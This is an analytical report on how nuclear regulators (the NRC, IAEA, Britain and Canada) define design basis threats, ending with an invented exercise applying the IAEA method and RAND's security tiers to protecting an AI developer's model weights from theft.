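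NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO could document that an objection came before a change, but not that it caused the change. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, an independent watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, where she said the audit detailed the industry's inappropriate influence on the NRC. The evidence better supports GAO's more cautious wording. Staff accepted NEI's figure for the vehicle bomb, but they kept the violent insider despite the high cost of defending against one.

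GAO recommended that a different NRC office collect the industry's comments, so that the people assessing the threat would not have to negotiate over it. It also asked the commissioners to write down how they decided that a threat was too much for a private guard force. In its reply, the NRC rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary. It said it had combined the two steps in 2003 only because of the urgency after September 11 and had since gone back to doing them in sequence. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, whose votes already explained their reasoning.

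GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. The NRC assigned the initial evaluation of outside comments to another branch. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cited the 2007 rule, which clarified that the enemy exemption was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. But that rule also rejected "detailed, prescriptive criteria", so the commissioners still had no published way to decide which lesser threats were too much for private guards.

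The audit also examined the mock attacks the NRC uses to test plants. By November 2005 the agency had run its new exercises at 20 of the 65 sites. At one site, the attackers destroyed three of four targets because the barriers did not delay them long enough for guards to intercept them. The plant then added delay locks to its doors and moved some guards. At another, an employee's gestures during a safety walk may have revealed that evening's targets to the guards.

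The mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the DBT. An exercise could therefore show that a plant fell short of the DBT, but not that the DBT was too weak. The NRC had recently approved stronger mock attacks, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly defeated the first two standard attacks.

### From secret orders to a public rule

The advocacy group Public Citizen and a Californian community group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued because the NRC had changed the DBT without the usual rulemaking procedures. The case became moot when the agency agreed to write a regulation. Congress also required the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, to revise the DBT by regulation and to consider 12 factors.

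Congress told the NRC to "consider" a list of factors, which left the agency free to leave them out. The first was the events of September 11. Others covered physical, cyber and biochemical threats, large coordinated teams, help from several employees, suicide attacks, attacks by air or water, large explosives, modern weapons, and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant. The rest concerned long-lasting fires, attacks on spent fuel shipments, emergency planning and theft of nuclear material.

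On 29 January 2007 four commissioners approved the final rule, while Gregory Jaczko disapproved of part of it, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007). The rule took effect in April. It replaced "several persons" with attackers who might come as one group, several groups or separate individuals, through one entrance or many. Under the rule, these attackers were willing to "kill or be killed" and knew which equipment to attack. Their vehicles were no longer limited to those with four-wheel drive, they could use boats to carry people or bombs, and they could coordinate a bomb with an assault.

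The NRC treated only some of the factors as threats. It considered fire a result of an attack, and it handled emergency planning and fuel shipments through other requirements.

Some changes made the published threat broader but less informative. The old text covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons. The new text drops "up to and", so these weapons are no longer the stated maximum. The old rule described a lone insider and, for theft, a conspiracy among insiders. The new rule lists "an internal threat" for both sabotage and theft, without giving a number of people. The published requirements for sabotage and theft are now the same, and the differences are in restricted guidance.

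That guidance also contains details that the NRC withholds, such as the specific weapons, the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. The guide on sabotage is Safeguards Information, and the guide on theft is classified. The NRC can update this material after a threat review without changing the regulation, as long as the new details fit within the published text.

Citizen groups and the industry both objected to this arrangement. The citizen groups said the NRC was turning secret orders into a rule without giving the public enough to comment on. NEI had seen the draft guidance, as had New Jersey and Illinois, but the industry still feared that the NRC could change the details without proper consultation. The NRC answered that people could suggest attacker numbers and weapons without seeing the secret ones, and that the guidance was not legally binding. The secret details matter a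 great deal because the mock attacks use them, so a plant that planned for too few attackers would find out in an exercise.

### Cyber attack becomes part of the threat

The NRC explicitly added only one element, cyber attack, between the proposed and final versions of the rule. It had told plants in February 2002 to address computer vulnerabilities, and the 2003 orders also mentioned cyber threats. A commenter then asked the NRC to include cyber attack in the DBT, and the NRC agreed. It defined the capability as exploiting weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to change or destroy data and code, block access, or stop the computers and the equipment they control from working.

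The published threat does not say how skilled or well funded the hackers are. This is a larger gap than the missing number of armed attackers, because an engineer can at least test a wall against a stated bomb. The NRC addressed protection separately in March 2009, when its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) put requirements from the earlier orders into regulations and added new ones. One new section, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect important digital systems against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT. The DBT therefore applies to both physical security and cybersecurity, although the published version describes physical attacks in far more detail.

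### What a private guard force can reasonably stop

The NRC describes the DBT as the largest threat it believes a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. It justifies this limit on the legal ground that plant guards generally have access only to weapons available to civilians. The 2005 act let the NRC authorise more sophisticated weapons, but the most powerful remain reserved for the military and the police. In 2003 the commissioners also clarified that guards must stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment but don't have to "defeat" them, which might require offensive tactics that private guards cannot legally use.

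In the 2007 rule, the NRC also separated this limit from the 1967 enemy exemption. Its DBT does not depend on the attackers' identity, nationality or sponsor, so an attack can be too strong to include in the DBT even if no enemy state is behind it. The NRC could also strengthen the DBT later if guards acquired better means of defence. It thus rejected the industry's argument that any increase in the threat would conflict with the exemption.

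The limit is much less clear for the number of attackers, because an owner can legally hire more guards. A 1987 court decision, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, bars the agency from considering cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. In its reply brief in a later lawsuit, Public Citizen argued that the NRC had never given a coherent reason, other than the expense of more guards, why it would be unreasonable to require plants to defend against a larger force.

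The NRC denied that cost defined the DBT. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards, and had considered cost only in the details of how plants should comply. The 2003 process gives reason to doubt this. The NRC had asked the industry for cost estimates and given the commissioners a summary, and GAO found that individual commissioners had emphasised factors such as the cost and practicality of defences. The 2007 rule then carried similar requirements into regulation. This evidence shows that cost was part of the discussion about which attackers a plant should face, but it doesn't prove that cost determined the secret number of attackers, which the commissioners accepted as staff recommended it.

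Some commenters wanted the federal government to take over whatever private guards could not handle. The NRC said it had no power to federalise the guards and also opposed the idea. It estimated that federalising them would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and could cost well over $1 billion a year. It also worried that federal guards and the owner's operators would answer to different bosses in an emergency. Supporters could reply that the government already accepts responsibility for attacks beyond the DBT, so keeping the guards private doesn't make those attacks less likely.

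The NRC also declined to draw a clear line between the owner's duties and the government's. It said a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, because plants and public agencies should combine their resources. It expected guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the DBT, though with less and less effect. Cooperation makes sense during an attack, but it doesn't settle who should pay beforehand to prepare for an attacker just above the DBT.

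### Aircraft attack and Public Citizen v. NRC

About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule called for physical protection against aircraft. Many supported "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it reached important buildings. Others asked for no-fly zones or anti-aircraft weapons.

The NRC decided that active defence against aircraft belonged to the military and other federal agencies. Someone would have very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and a missile or falling wreckage could hurt people nearby. The agency also pointed to better airport screening, reinforced cockpit doors and other measures that made hijacking harder.

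These reasons do not rule out a steel shield, which needs no missiles and no permission to fire. The NRC rejected shields because it believed that measures to limit the damage after a crash were enough. From February 2002 it had required plants to prepare to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants found a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the core and cause a release that could affect public health. They also found that if a release did occur, there would be time to reduce its effects. The NRC still ordered additional measures in June 2006. Its case against shields depended on those studies, whose full details the public could not see, and on how well the few plants studied represented the rest.

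Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace, joined by New York State, challenged the new rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued that leaving out air attacks was arbitrary and unlawful (Judge Hall, *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2009). They also challenged the private-guard limit. The court rejected the challenge on 24 July 2009, with one judge dissenting in part.

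Congress had told the NRC to consider air attacks, and the agency did so before excluding them, according to ELR's legal digest *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The court accepted the NRC's position that private guards cannot be expected to face every threat. Courthouse News reported the court's central distinction, that the law requires "adequate protection", not "absolute protection" against every possible attack.

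That distinction answers the claim that plants must withstand every possible attack, but it does not settle how much protection is adequate. As in the Turkey Point case of 1968, the judges decided only that the regulator had the authority to set the limit it chose.

### The Department of Energy's stricter threat

The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, writes its own DBTs. GAO compared the NRC's 2003 DBT with the one DOE issued in October 2004 for sites where sabotage could release radioactive material. The two agencies used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers and had similar analyses of past vehicle bombs. But DOE's DBT included weapons that the NRC had left out, some of which NRC staff had considered and then removed. Including them would have forced commercial plants to add substantial security measures.

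This comparison is some of the best evidence that policy, as well as intelligence, shaped the NRC's design basis threat. The comparison is imperfect because the sites differ and GAO did not compare the protection actually in place. Still, NRC staff had described a long-standing commitment to comparable protection for comparable facilities, and the two agencies reached different conclusions from much the same information. This is probably partly because DOE is a government department protecting its own sites, so it has less reason to consider what a private company can handle.

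DOE set a still higher standard for sites holding nuclear weapons or material for them. The NRC agreed with this graded approach and had a stricter DBT for its licensees that held such material than for power plants. Stealing a weapon could have far worse consequences than sabotaging a reactor, so it would be unfair to criticise the NRC simply because a reactor has weaker protection than a weapons site.

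That justification doesn't work when two sites hold similar material. GAO found that DOE and the NRC required different protection for comparable weapons-grade material, so the level of protection depended partly on which agency was in charge. DOE also revised its threat repeatedly between 2003 and 2008. Frequent revision can keep a threat statement current, but a site may still be building defences against one version when DOE issues the next. The NRC's commissioners had tried to avoid this in 2003 by promising a period of "regulatory stability" after their own changes.

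### The American rule in late 2026

In September 2025 the NRC was still using the 2007 rule to explain the DBT to the public. By then the agency had begun rewriting much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, issued that May. Its largest proposal, a 553-page document published on 1 July 2026, covers subjects including licensing, siting and emergency preparedness. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* does not include Part 73, which contains the DBT, in its list of the parts of the regulations that the proposal would amend. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

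Two other proposals deal with security more directly. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new requirements for producing, using, storing and securing nuclear material (Edwards, 2026, *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*). The requirements would affect fuel-cycle facilities, and the DBT for theft applies to those that hold the most sensitive material.

The other proposal would create a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors of similarly low risk. To qualify, a developer would have to show that the radiation dose at the site boundary would not exceed 1 rem in an accident. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists "security by design" among the features the NRC would consider, meaning that the reactor's design should address security risks where possible. This could reduce a plant's dependence on guards,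 but a low dose in an accident does not by itself show how large a dose sabotage could cause.

By early September the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules that the executive order required, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Owners do not have to follow a proposed rule until the NRC adopts it.

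## The international method for deriving a threat, 2009 to 2021

The IAEA added the design basis threat to its recommendations on physical protection in 1999, and some member states asked for workshops on how to write one. In 2009 the IAEA published a guide setting out a method, which it had prepared with specialists from seven countries, including the United States, Russia and France. It replaced that guide with a revised one in May 2021. States don't have to follow either guide.

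Under this method, officials first work out who might attack, and only then decide which of those attackers the operator must stop. In 2003 the NRC had combined these steps by asking the industry about cost and feasibility while its analysts were still assessing the intelligence.

### Why the 2009 guide needed revising

Experts the IAEA consulted thought the 2009 method was sound in principle. The agency's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), its plan for the revision, gave several reasons to change the guide, two of which concerned computers. The 2009 list of attackers' attributes had only one entry for "cyber" skills, but the IAEA had since told states to protect their sites' computer systems in line with the threat assessment or DBT. The guide also gave too little help with insiders who carry out or assist a cyber attack.

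The other complaints came from a 2014 workshop. Member states found the term "threat assessment" ambiguous when the agency used it to mean an alternative to a DBT. They also wanted to know how to write a DBT for a particular facility or transport route.

### Five steps and who does them

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign roles | The state | Defined duties for the regulator, other authorities and operators |
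| 2. Assess the national threat | Intelligence agencies, police, military, regulator and others, under a lead authority | A documented account of credible attackers |
| 3. Write the threat statement | The authority that the state has made responsible for it | One or more DBTs or representative threat statements |
| 4. Use the statement | The regulator and the operators | Requirements, attack scenarios and security plans |
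| 5. Keep everything valid | The authorities, with operators' help when a threat appears suddenly | Regular reviews, and revisions if necessary |

In 2009 the IAEA recommended that a single authority, the one overseeing nuclear security, develop, use and maintain the DBT, because that authority understood the protection the DBT would influence. The 2021 edition lets states split the work, provided that they define the roles clearly and practise coordinating them.

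Operators can also report local threats and past incidents and, if the regulator asks, explain what a proposed threat statement would cost them. The IAEA therefore accepts the kind of industry input that the NRC sought in 2003, but it treats cost as relevant to the threat statement in step 3, not to the national assessment in step 2.

### The national assessment

A national threat assessment covers the motives, intentions and capabilities of credible attackers, but not specific plans of attack. Officials collect information from sources such as intelligence agencies, customs, Interpol, operators and the press. The IAEA advises them to combine several sources and to judge each one's technical expertise as well as its trustworthiness, because an honest informant who knows nothing about explosives can still describe a bomb incorrectly.

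There are few nuclear attacks to study, so the agency suggests looking at threats to other critical infrastructure, much as Sandia and RAND looked at bank thefts in the 1970s. It also advises officials to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has demonstrated. That advice would have counted against the NRC's 1991 decision on truck bombs, which relied mostly on the record of past attacks. The 2021 edition adds attackers who work in stages over a long period and attackers who tamper with equipment or software before it reaches the site.

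For each attacker, officials should consider at least 20 attributes, up from 15 in 2009. These fall into five groups, although the IAEA gives them as a single list.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Aims and determination | Motivation, intentions, persistence, dedication |
| Size and equipment | Number of people, weapons, explosives, tools, transport |
| Skill and knowledge | Tactics, planning skills, practical skills, computer skills, knowledge of the target |
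| Ways in | Likely modes of access, influence over operations or staff, insiders they could exploit |
| Backing and record | Funding, support structures, demonstrated capabilities |

An attacker's aims and determination help officials judge which targets he would choose and how much danger would deter him. Persistence, added in 2021, matters a great deal for attacks on computers, because a hacker who fails can often try again the next day, while a failed armed assault usually leaves the attackers dead or in custody.

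The size and equipment of a group largely determine how long a barrier holds and whether the guards win. A count of the group should include the people who coordinate and support an attack, as well as those who carry it out. Skill and knowledge determine how well the group uses its equipment. In Sandia's 1970s study, Fine found skill and knowledge much scarcer than weapons or tools.

Officials consider both physical entry and entry through computer networks. For insiders, they consider how many there might be, whether they would act or only pass on information, and whether they would use violence. Money and local sympathisers can sustain a long operation. An attacker's record is useful evidence, but it covers only past actions.

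The agency greatly expanded the entry on computer skills between 2009 and 2021. The 2009 entry covered direct support for physical attacks, intelligence gathering, computer-based attacks and raising money. The 2021 entry includes knowledge of control systems, testing for vulnerabilities, monitoring a network, and making an attack look like someone else's work. Officials won't have evidence on every attribute of every attacker, so they have to judge how much the missing evidence matters.

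### When a less detailed statement will do

The IAEA suggests that states consider a DBT for the theft of Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive category, and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences.

For less dangerous material, the agency still suggests considering a DBT when a known attacker may intend to strike, when a highly capable attacker's intentions are unclear, or when the evidence is too poor to rely on. It reasons that, even with poor evidence, a DBT gives greater assurance of sufficient protection than a rough description of the attackers would.

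In other cases the regulator can use a representative threat statement. The 2009 edition called this an "alternative threat statement" and covered it in about half a page. In 2021 the agency set out four tasks for drafting one. These match the tasks for a DBT, except that nobody tailors the result to a site. Fewer organisations may take part, and they typically work less rigorously. The regulator, not the operator, then devises the attack scenarios.

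This spares each hospital with a radioactive source from analysing terrorist threats itself, but an attack method that the regulator overlooks may work at all of them.

### Drafting a DBT for an invented reactor

Suppose a small research reactor on a university campus, far from navigable water, makes isotopes for hospitals. Thieves might want its fresh fuel, and a saboteur could expose people nearby to radiation. The national threat assessment lists a terrorist group that has carried out armed attacks, a criminal gang that bribes warehouse staff to help it steal, a foreign commando unit, and vandals who spray slogans on public buildings.

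In the **screening** step, officials identify the targets where an attack could have radiological consequences that the state defines as unacceptable. They then drop any attacker who could not cause those consequences, such as the vandals, who couldn't cause a release even if nobody stopped them. Officials don't count existing protection, so the gang stays on the list even if the fuel store has an excellent lock.

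Next, officials look at motives. They may drop an attacker who has neither the motivation nor the intention to cause such harm, but the IAEA urges caution if the attacker is highly capable. Officials should ask whether his apparent motives really are inconsistent with causing that harm, and how good the evidence is. The gang has never shown any interest in uranium, but it stays on the list because it steals for money and would only need a buyer. The commando unit stays too, because its government could change its intentions much faster than the university could build a wall.

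Officials record why they dropped each attacker from the list and reconsider if they learn something relevant. For example, a group of vandals may need to go back on the list if it recruits a reactor technician.

In the collating step, officials sort the remaining attackers into types and give each type a realistic set of attributes. They should not simply combine the most extreme value of each attribute. That would produce something like Fine's "high-level" composite, which he considered artificial. At the reactor, it would produce a group with the commandos' training, the terrorists' willingness to die and the gang's paid insider. This combination is unrealistic because gangs that steal for money generally want to survive.

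In 2009 the IAEA noted that some extreme attacker attributes may be incompatible. A site that plans for all of them together could spend heavily on defending against a group that doesn't exist. But if officials reject a combination as unrealistic, there is a risk that someone will still try it.

**Adjusting for policy.** Officials may now change the description for reasons other than the evidence about attackers. They can be conservative, for example by allowing for poor data, attackers who become stronger over time, or threats they have little or no intelligence about. They can also weigh the reactor's benefit to society against the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it. The IAEA suggests a comparison with how other dangerous things, such as explosives and biological agents, are protected.

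Public confidence and the confidence of neighbouring countries also matter. The agency expects conservatism and these other policy factors to raise the assumed capabilities, while cost-benefit considerations may lower them. It offers no formula for balancing these considerations.

For the reactor, officials have no evidence that the terrorists can attack computers, but the group has enough money to buy malware, so the officials add computer attacks to the DBT. They also take out the large vehicle bomb because they decide that the university cannot reasonably protect itself against one, and the city agrees to close the road beside the reactor.

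In 2003 the NRC adopted a smaller vehicle bomb for its design basis threat, partly because defending against a larger one would not be practical. The international method allows such a reduction, but only after officials have finished the national threat assessment. The assessment would still include the larger bomb, so another official could later see what the reduction had removed.

The safeguards at this stage are fairly weak, though. The IAEA tells officials to document why they exclude an attacker during screening, but it doesn't tell them to document reductions they make on policy grounds. GAO had asked the NRC's commissioners to document how they made this kind of decision. In 2009 the IAEA warned that concern about costs should not lead to understating the threat, but the 2021 edition omits that warning.

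**Tailoring.** The 2021 edition made tailoring a separate task because states had asked for help with individual facilities. Officials consider the site's location, design, working practices and any local threats. They can leave boats out of the reactor's DBT because there is no navigable water nearby. A good lock doesn't justify leaving out the gang in the same way, because the university could remove the lock, while the local geography is unlikely to change. Tailoring can also make the attackers stronger. The reactor offers public tours, so officials assume that outsiders know its layout.

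**Finalising.** The lead authority asks other authorities and affected parties for comments. The university may object to the cost of guards, and the health ministry may worry about the supply of isotopes. The lead authority then makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it.

The IAEA provides a model table with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. A condensed version for the reactor could look like this:

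| Attribute | Armed attackers | Unarmed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Sabotage | Theft |
| Number | Small group | One or two outsiders |
| Funding | High | Low |
| Inside help | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth, then force | Stealth |
| Planning | Knows the layout; can create a diversion or combine physical and cyber attacks | Knows the layout |
| Willing to kill or die | Yes | No |
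| Route | Road | Road |
| Weapons and explosives | Automatic weapons; explosives that people can carry | None |
| Tools | Hand and power tools | Hand tools and anything available on site |
| Type of insider | Someone with authorised access | Maintenance worker or material handler |
| Software | Purchased malware | Standard software |
| Computer expertise | Can use commercial tools and trick staff into giving access | Knows the site's IT system |
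| Can tamper with the supply chain | No | No |
| Persistence of cyber attack | Repeated attempts | Long-term access through the insider |

A real DBT would give an exact number of attackers and an exact quantity of explosives, and the state would keep it confidential.

The model's entries on computers are much less precise. Officials can choose between standard software, malware and the attackers' own tools, but there is no entry for how many hackers work on the attack or for how many months. Like the NRC's published rule on cyber attack, these entries give an engineer little to test against. This matters most for things that can be stolen over a network, such as an AI model's weights.

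### Where the state takes over

The commando unit passed the screening but is not in the table, because it is above the threshold the state set for the university and therefore beyond the design basis. The university may still have to help against the commandos, for example by shutting down the reactor and sounding the alarm.

In 2009 the IAEA set two thresholds for attacker capability. The operator was mainly responsible for protecting against attackers up to the first, the DBT. The state was mainly responsible for protecting against stronger attackers up to the second, which marked the greatest threat against which protection would be "reasonably ensured". Nobody would set aside resources for attackers above the second threshold, although existing defences might still have some effect on them.

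The 2021 edition has only the first line. The IAEA now says that the state should develop measures against attackers beyond the design basis and consider them in its contingency plan. On paper, someone is now responsible for defending against every attacker. But states also have limited money and soldiers, so in practice there are still attackers too capable for anyone to have prepared for, which the IAEA acknowledged more openly in 2009.

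The choice of threshold depends on cost, on how much security disrupts the site's work, and on what the operator can manage. This may encourage operators to argue that they can manage very little. Lowering the threshold immediately reduces the operator's duties, but it makes the site no safer unless the state provides protection that can arrive in time. For example, soldiers based two hours away can't stop commandos who need ten minutes.

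### From the threat statement to a security plan

A DBT describes attackers but not what they do at a particular site. Under a performance-based rule, the operator works with the regulator to turn the DBT into attack scenarios. Each scenario sets out the attackers' likely route, how long they need to get through each barrier, and the chance that each sensor detects them. A sizing calculation such as Sandia's EASI uses these as inputs.

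The IAEA wants the scenarios to cover all credible combinations of the stated attributes, including cooperation between insiders and outsiders. They should also include blended attacks, such as an armed team that gets in with electronically forged credentials. The operator designs its protection against these scenarios, and the regulator evaluates the plan. The regulator needs to examine the scenarios closely, because an operator could easily satisfy even a demanding DBT by choosing scenarios that are simple to defend against.

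A state may also want the operator of a new building to design against stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because adding protection during design usually costs less than adding it to a working reactor.

### Regular reviews and sudden threats

In 2009 the IAEA let the authorities decide how often to review a DBT. The 2021 edition suggests starting a review at regular intervals, such as every 12 to 18 months. A new law, a change in the material at a site, a request from an operator, or an attack anywhere in the world that changes officials' view of the threat may prompt an earlier review. Officials repeat the original assessment process, but they don't have to change the DBT if it is still valid.

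Because an attacker may acquire a dangerous new capability between reviews, the IAEA recommends a separate process for sharing threat information quickly between authorities and operators. An operator who hears of a new threat informally should tell the regulator, so that officials can judge whether it is credible and how urgently to respond.

The agency also suggests agreeing in advance on several alert levels, with extra security measures for each. When the level rises, the university could cancel its public tours and bring in more guards the same day. It could not thicken the reactor building's walls that quickly, so alert levels cannot replace a DBT that allows for stronger attackers from the start.

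### Britain and Canada

The British government writes the DBT, and the nuclear regulator checks how sites use it. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Threat* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, the government owns the document because it marks the capabilities above which the government accepts primary responsibility. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy issued it at the time, using assessments from several departments and agencies. The regulator therefore does not have to negotiate the threat with the companies it inspects, but some conflict of interest may remain because the issuing department was also responsible for energy and industry.

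The British DBT covers attackers on both sides of the threshold. Operators use the "Operator-responsibility" threats to write scenarios for their own sites and consider how to limit the effects of the "State-responsibility" ones. No statute explicitly requires operators to use the DBT, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats its use as a condition of approving a security plan. The government reviews the DBT every year and routinely revises it every three years. In between, the regulator expects operators to gather their own intelligence on new threats, particularly cyber threats.

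Britain has also kept physical and cyber threats apart to some extent. The 2020 security case for the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed for Britain, listed a "Cyber Design Basis Threat" alongside planning assumptions about malicious capabilities. By contrast, the IAEA's model table puts both kinds of capability in one description, which makes it harder to overlook an attacker who combines them.

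The public sees very little of this. The DBT is classified as SECRET, and some sites have nowhere suitable to store it and must consult it elsewhere. In June 2002, a minister told Parliament that he could publish no further details (Hansard, 2002). He said that the director of civil nuclear security made sure that operators could protect against the DBT and that their ability was tested.

Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) require the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, to identify any person or group that "may have the capability, motivation and intent" to sabotage a high-security site (one with Category I or II nuclear material) or steal nuclear material from it. The Commission then informs the licensees, who must design their security with those attackers in mind. Without the word "may", the Commission could leave out a capable attacker whose intentions it didn't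 know.

Each Canadian licensee must also carry out its own threat and risk assessment at least every five years and review it at least once a year. The operator of a high-security site must take account of any additional threats it finds, so it can add attackers to the Commission's list but cannot remove any. Its security plan must include an analysis of how long each barrier would delay the attackers, with supporting data. The operator must also make written arrangements in advance with an outside force, such as the police or a military unit, that can intervene effectively, alone or with the site's own guards.

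The Commission sets no DBT for less sensitive facilities, including some reactors. Their operators must follow some prescriptive rules but otherwise plan against the threats identified in their own assessments. They must send the results to the Commission within 60 days.

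## The two methods applied to one AI developer

The IAEA wrote its method for nuclear and other radioactive material, but officials could follow the same steps for a company that holds dangerous model weights. Applying those steps to one company, and then placing the same attackers on RAND's five tiers, makes the differences between the two methods easier to see.

In this illustrative exercise, the company, its attackers and every figure about them are invented. The company sells online access to a frontier model, and its tests suggest that the newest version could help someone make a biological weapon. The government therefore treats theft of a copy as an unacceptable consequence. Forty engineers have direct access to the weights, which are on servers in three data centres, one of them abroad.

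### A threat statement from the IAEA's five tasks

The national threat assessment lists hobbyist hackers, a criminal group that bribes employees, protesters who want to shut the company down, and a foreign intelligence service.

Screening by capability removed the vandals from the research reactor's list, but it removes nobody from the AI developer's list, not even the hobbyists. Officials disregard existing protection when they screen, and anyone can copy a file from an unprotected server.

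Officials then look at motives. They drop the protesters, because stealing the model would spread the thing the protesters want to stop. They keep the criminals, even though the criminals have never stolen an AI model, because someone who wanted a weapon might pay well for this model. They keep the intelligence service because its government has a rival AI programme.

In the collating task, officials group the hobbyists with the criminals, who can do anything the hobbyists can. They assume the criminals have recruited one employee, an engineer who maintains the servers. They don't assume the criminals have a stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, because no criminal group in the assessment has one.

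Officials then adjust the description in both directions for policy reasons. An undiscovered flaw might cost $500,000, which the criminals can afford, so officials add one to the description as a precaution. The intelligence service could assign far more people to the theft than the company could hold off, so officials limit the company's responsibility to an operation of 60 people lasting nine months and treat anything larger as beyond the design basis.

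Tailoring adds an online route that is always open, because customers use the model all day. It also adds a physical route at the foreign data centre, where local authorities cooperate with the intelligence service. The company then objects to the cost of defending against 60 specialists, but the lead authority keeps the figure and issues the statement.

| Attribute | Criminal group | Foreign intelligence service |
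|---|---|---|
| Aim | Steal the weights and sell them | Steal the weights and use them |
| People | 8, plus one employee | 60 |
| Time | 4 months | 9 months |
| Budget | $600,000 | $6 million |
| Inside help | Server engineer; active, non-violent | One employee, recruited or planted |
| Route | Online, or through the engineer | Online, through staff or suppliers, or in person at the foreign site |
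| Software | Purchased malware and one undiscovered flaw | Its own tools and a stock of undiscovered flaws |
| Can tamper with the supply chain | No | Yes |
| Persistence | Repeated attempts | Long-term hidden access |
| Willing to kill or die | No | No |

Unlike the IAEA's model table, the statement gives figures for money and time, which matter more than weapons in this case.

### The same attackers on RAND's scale

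RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each tier has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection needed to thwart attacks in that tier. The figures below are approximate upper limits for outside attackers in each tier.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Attacker in the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | None |
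| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | None |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Intelligence service |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The same service, if its government makes the theft a top priority |

The company needs SL3 against the criminals and SL4 against the intelligence service. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so SL4 should cover both. If the foreign government gives the theft top priority, the company needs SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024.

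The criminal group fits OC3 by its numbers, but RAND describes two kinds of attacker in this tier: outside groups with no existing access to the company, and insiders with good access but far less money and expertise. A team of eight hackers working with an engineer is neither. SL3 combines the measures against both kinds, but measures that stop each kind separately may fail when outsiders and an insider cooperate. For example, the engineer could dismiss the alert that the hackers set off.

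RAND also estimates how likely each tier is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. It scores each likelihood from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using an undiscovered software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many such flaws ready to use | 2 | 4 | 5 |
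| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Measures against an attack vector generally start at the lowest security level whose attacker tier scores above 1 for that vector. Defences against planted employees therefore start at SL4, and the company would need them against the intelligence service but not against the criminals.

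RAND's scores each cover a single operation, but RAND points out that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of success. A score of 1 can therefore understate the danger. If five groups each had a 20 percent chance of success and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67 percent. The IAEA tells officials to consider how often attacks might occur, although its model table has no entry for frequency.

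### Intelligence and expert judgement

The officials in the exercise could draw on secret reports about this intelligence service. RAND relied mainly on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. They included 14 people who worked at frontier AI companies, six government national security staff who specialised in information security, and two insider-threat specialists. The experts estimated how feasible the attacks were, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors.

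They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest tiers. The scores are therefore least certain for state attackers, about whom governments may have the most private information. AI companies can't easily get this information themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

Intelligence has limits too. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so officials might have to study thefts of other secrets. The IAEA warns that protection designed only for known threats may fail against future ones.

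The officials' main advantage is that they have reason to think a particular intelligence service wants this company's model, so they can justify requiring the company to defend against that service. RAND's tiers describe how strong an attack might be but not which tier a company should expect. RAND acknowledges that its levels do not by themselves determine how much security is required.

### One attacker or the best of many

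In the threat statement, the criminals cannot tamper with the supply chain, because nothing in the assessment suggests that they can. RAND, however, gives OC3 a 4 for compromising a company's services and equipment. They can both be right, because RAND scores each vector by the most capable actor in the tier. OC3 includes criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and none of them has to be good at everything.

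A full column of OC3 scores therefore resembles Fine's "high-level" composite, the kind of combination the IAEA tells officials to avoid. A company that prepares for all of OC3 may spend money defending against attacks that this criminal group would never try.

However, the company doesn't have to know which group will attack, and SL3 includes some protection in case the officials are wrong about the supply chain. RAND grouped these attackers partly because robust defence against each requires a similar level of investment. The method works less well for the attacker in the exercise, because a list of separate scores doesn't show what a gang and an insider can do together.

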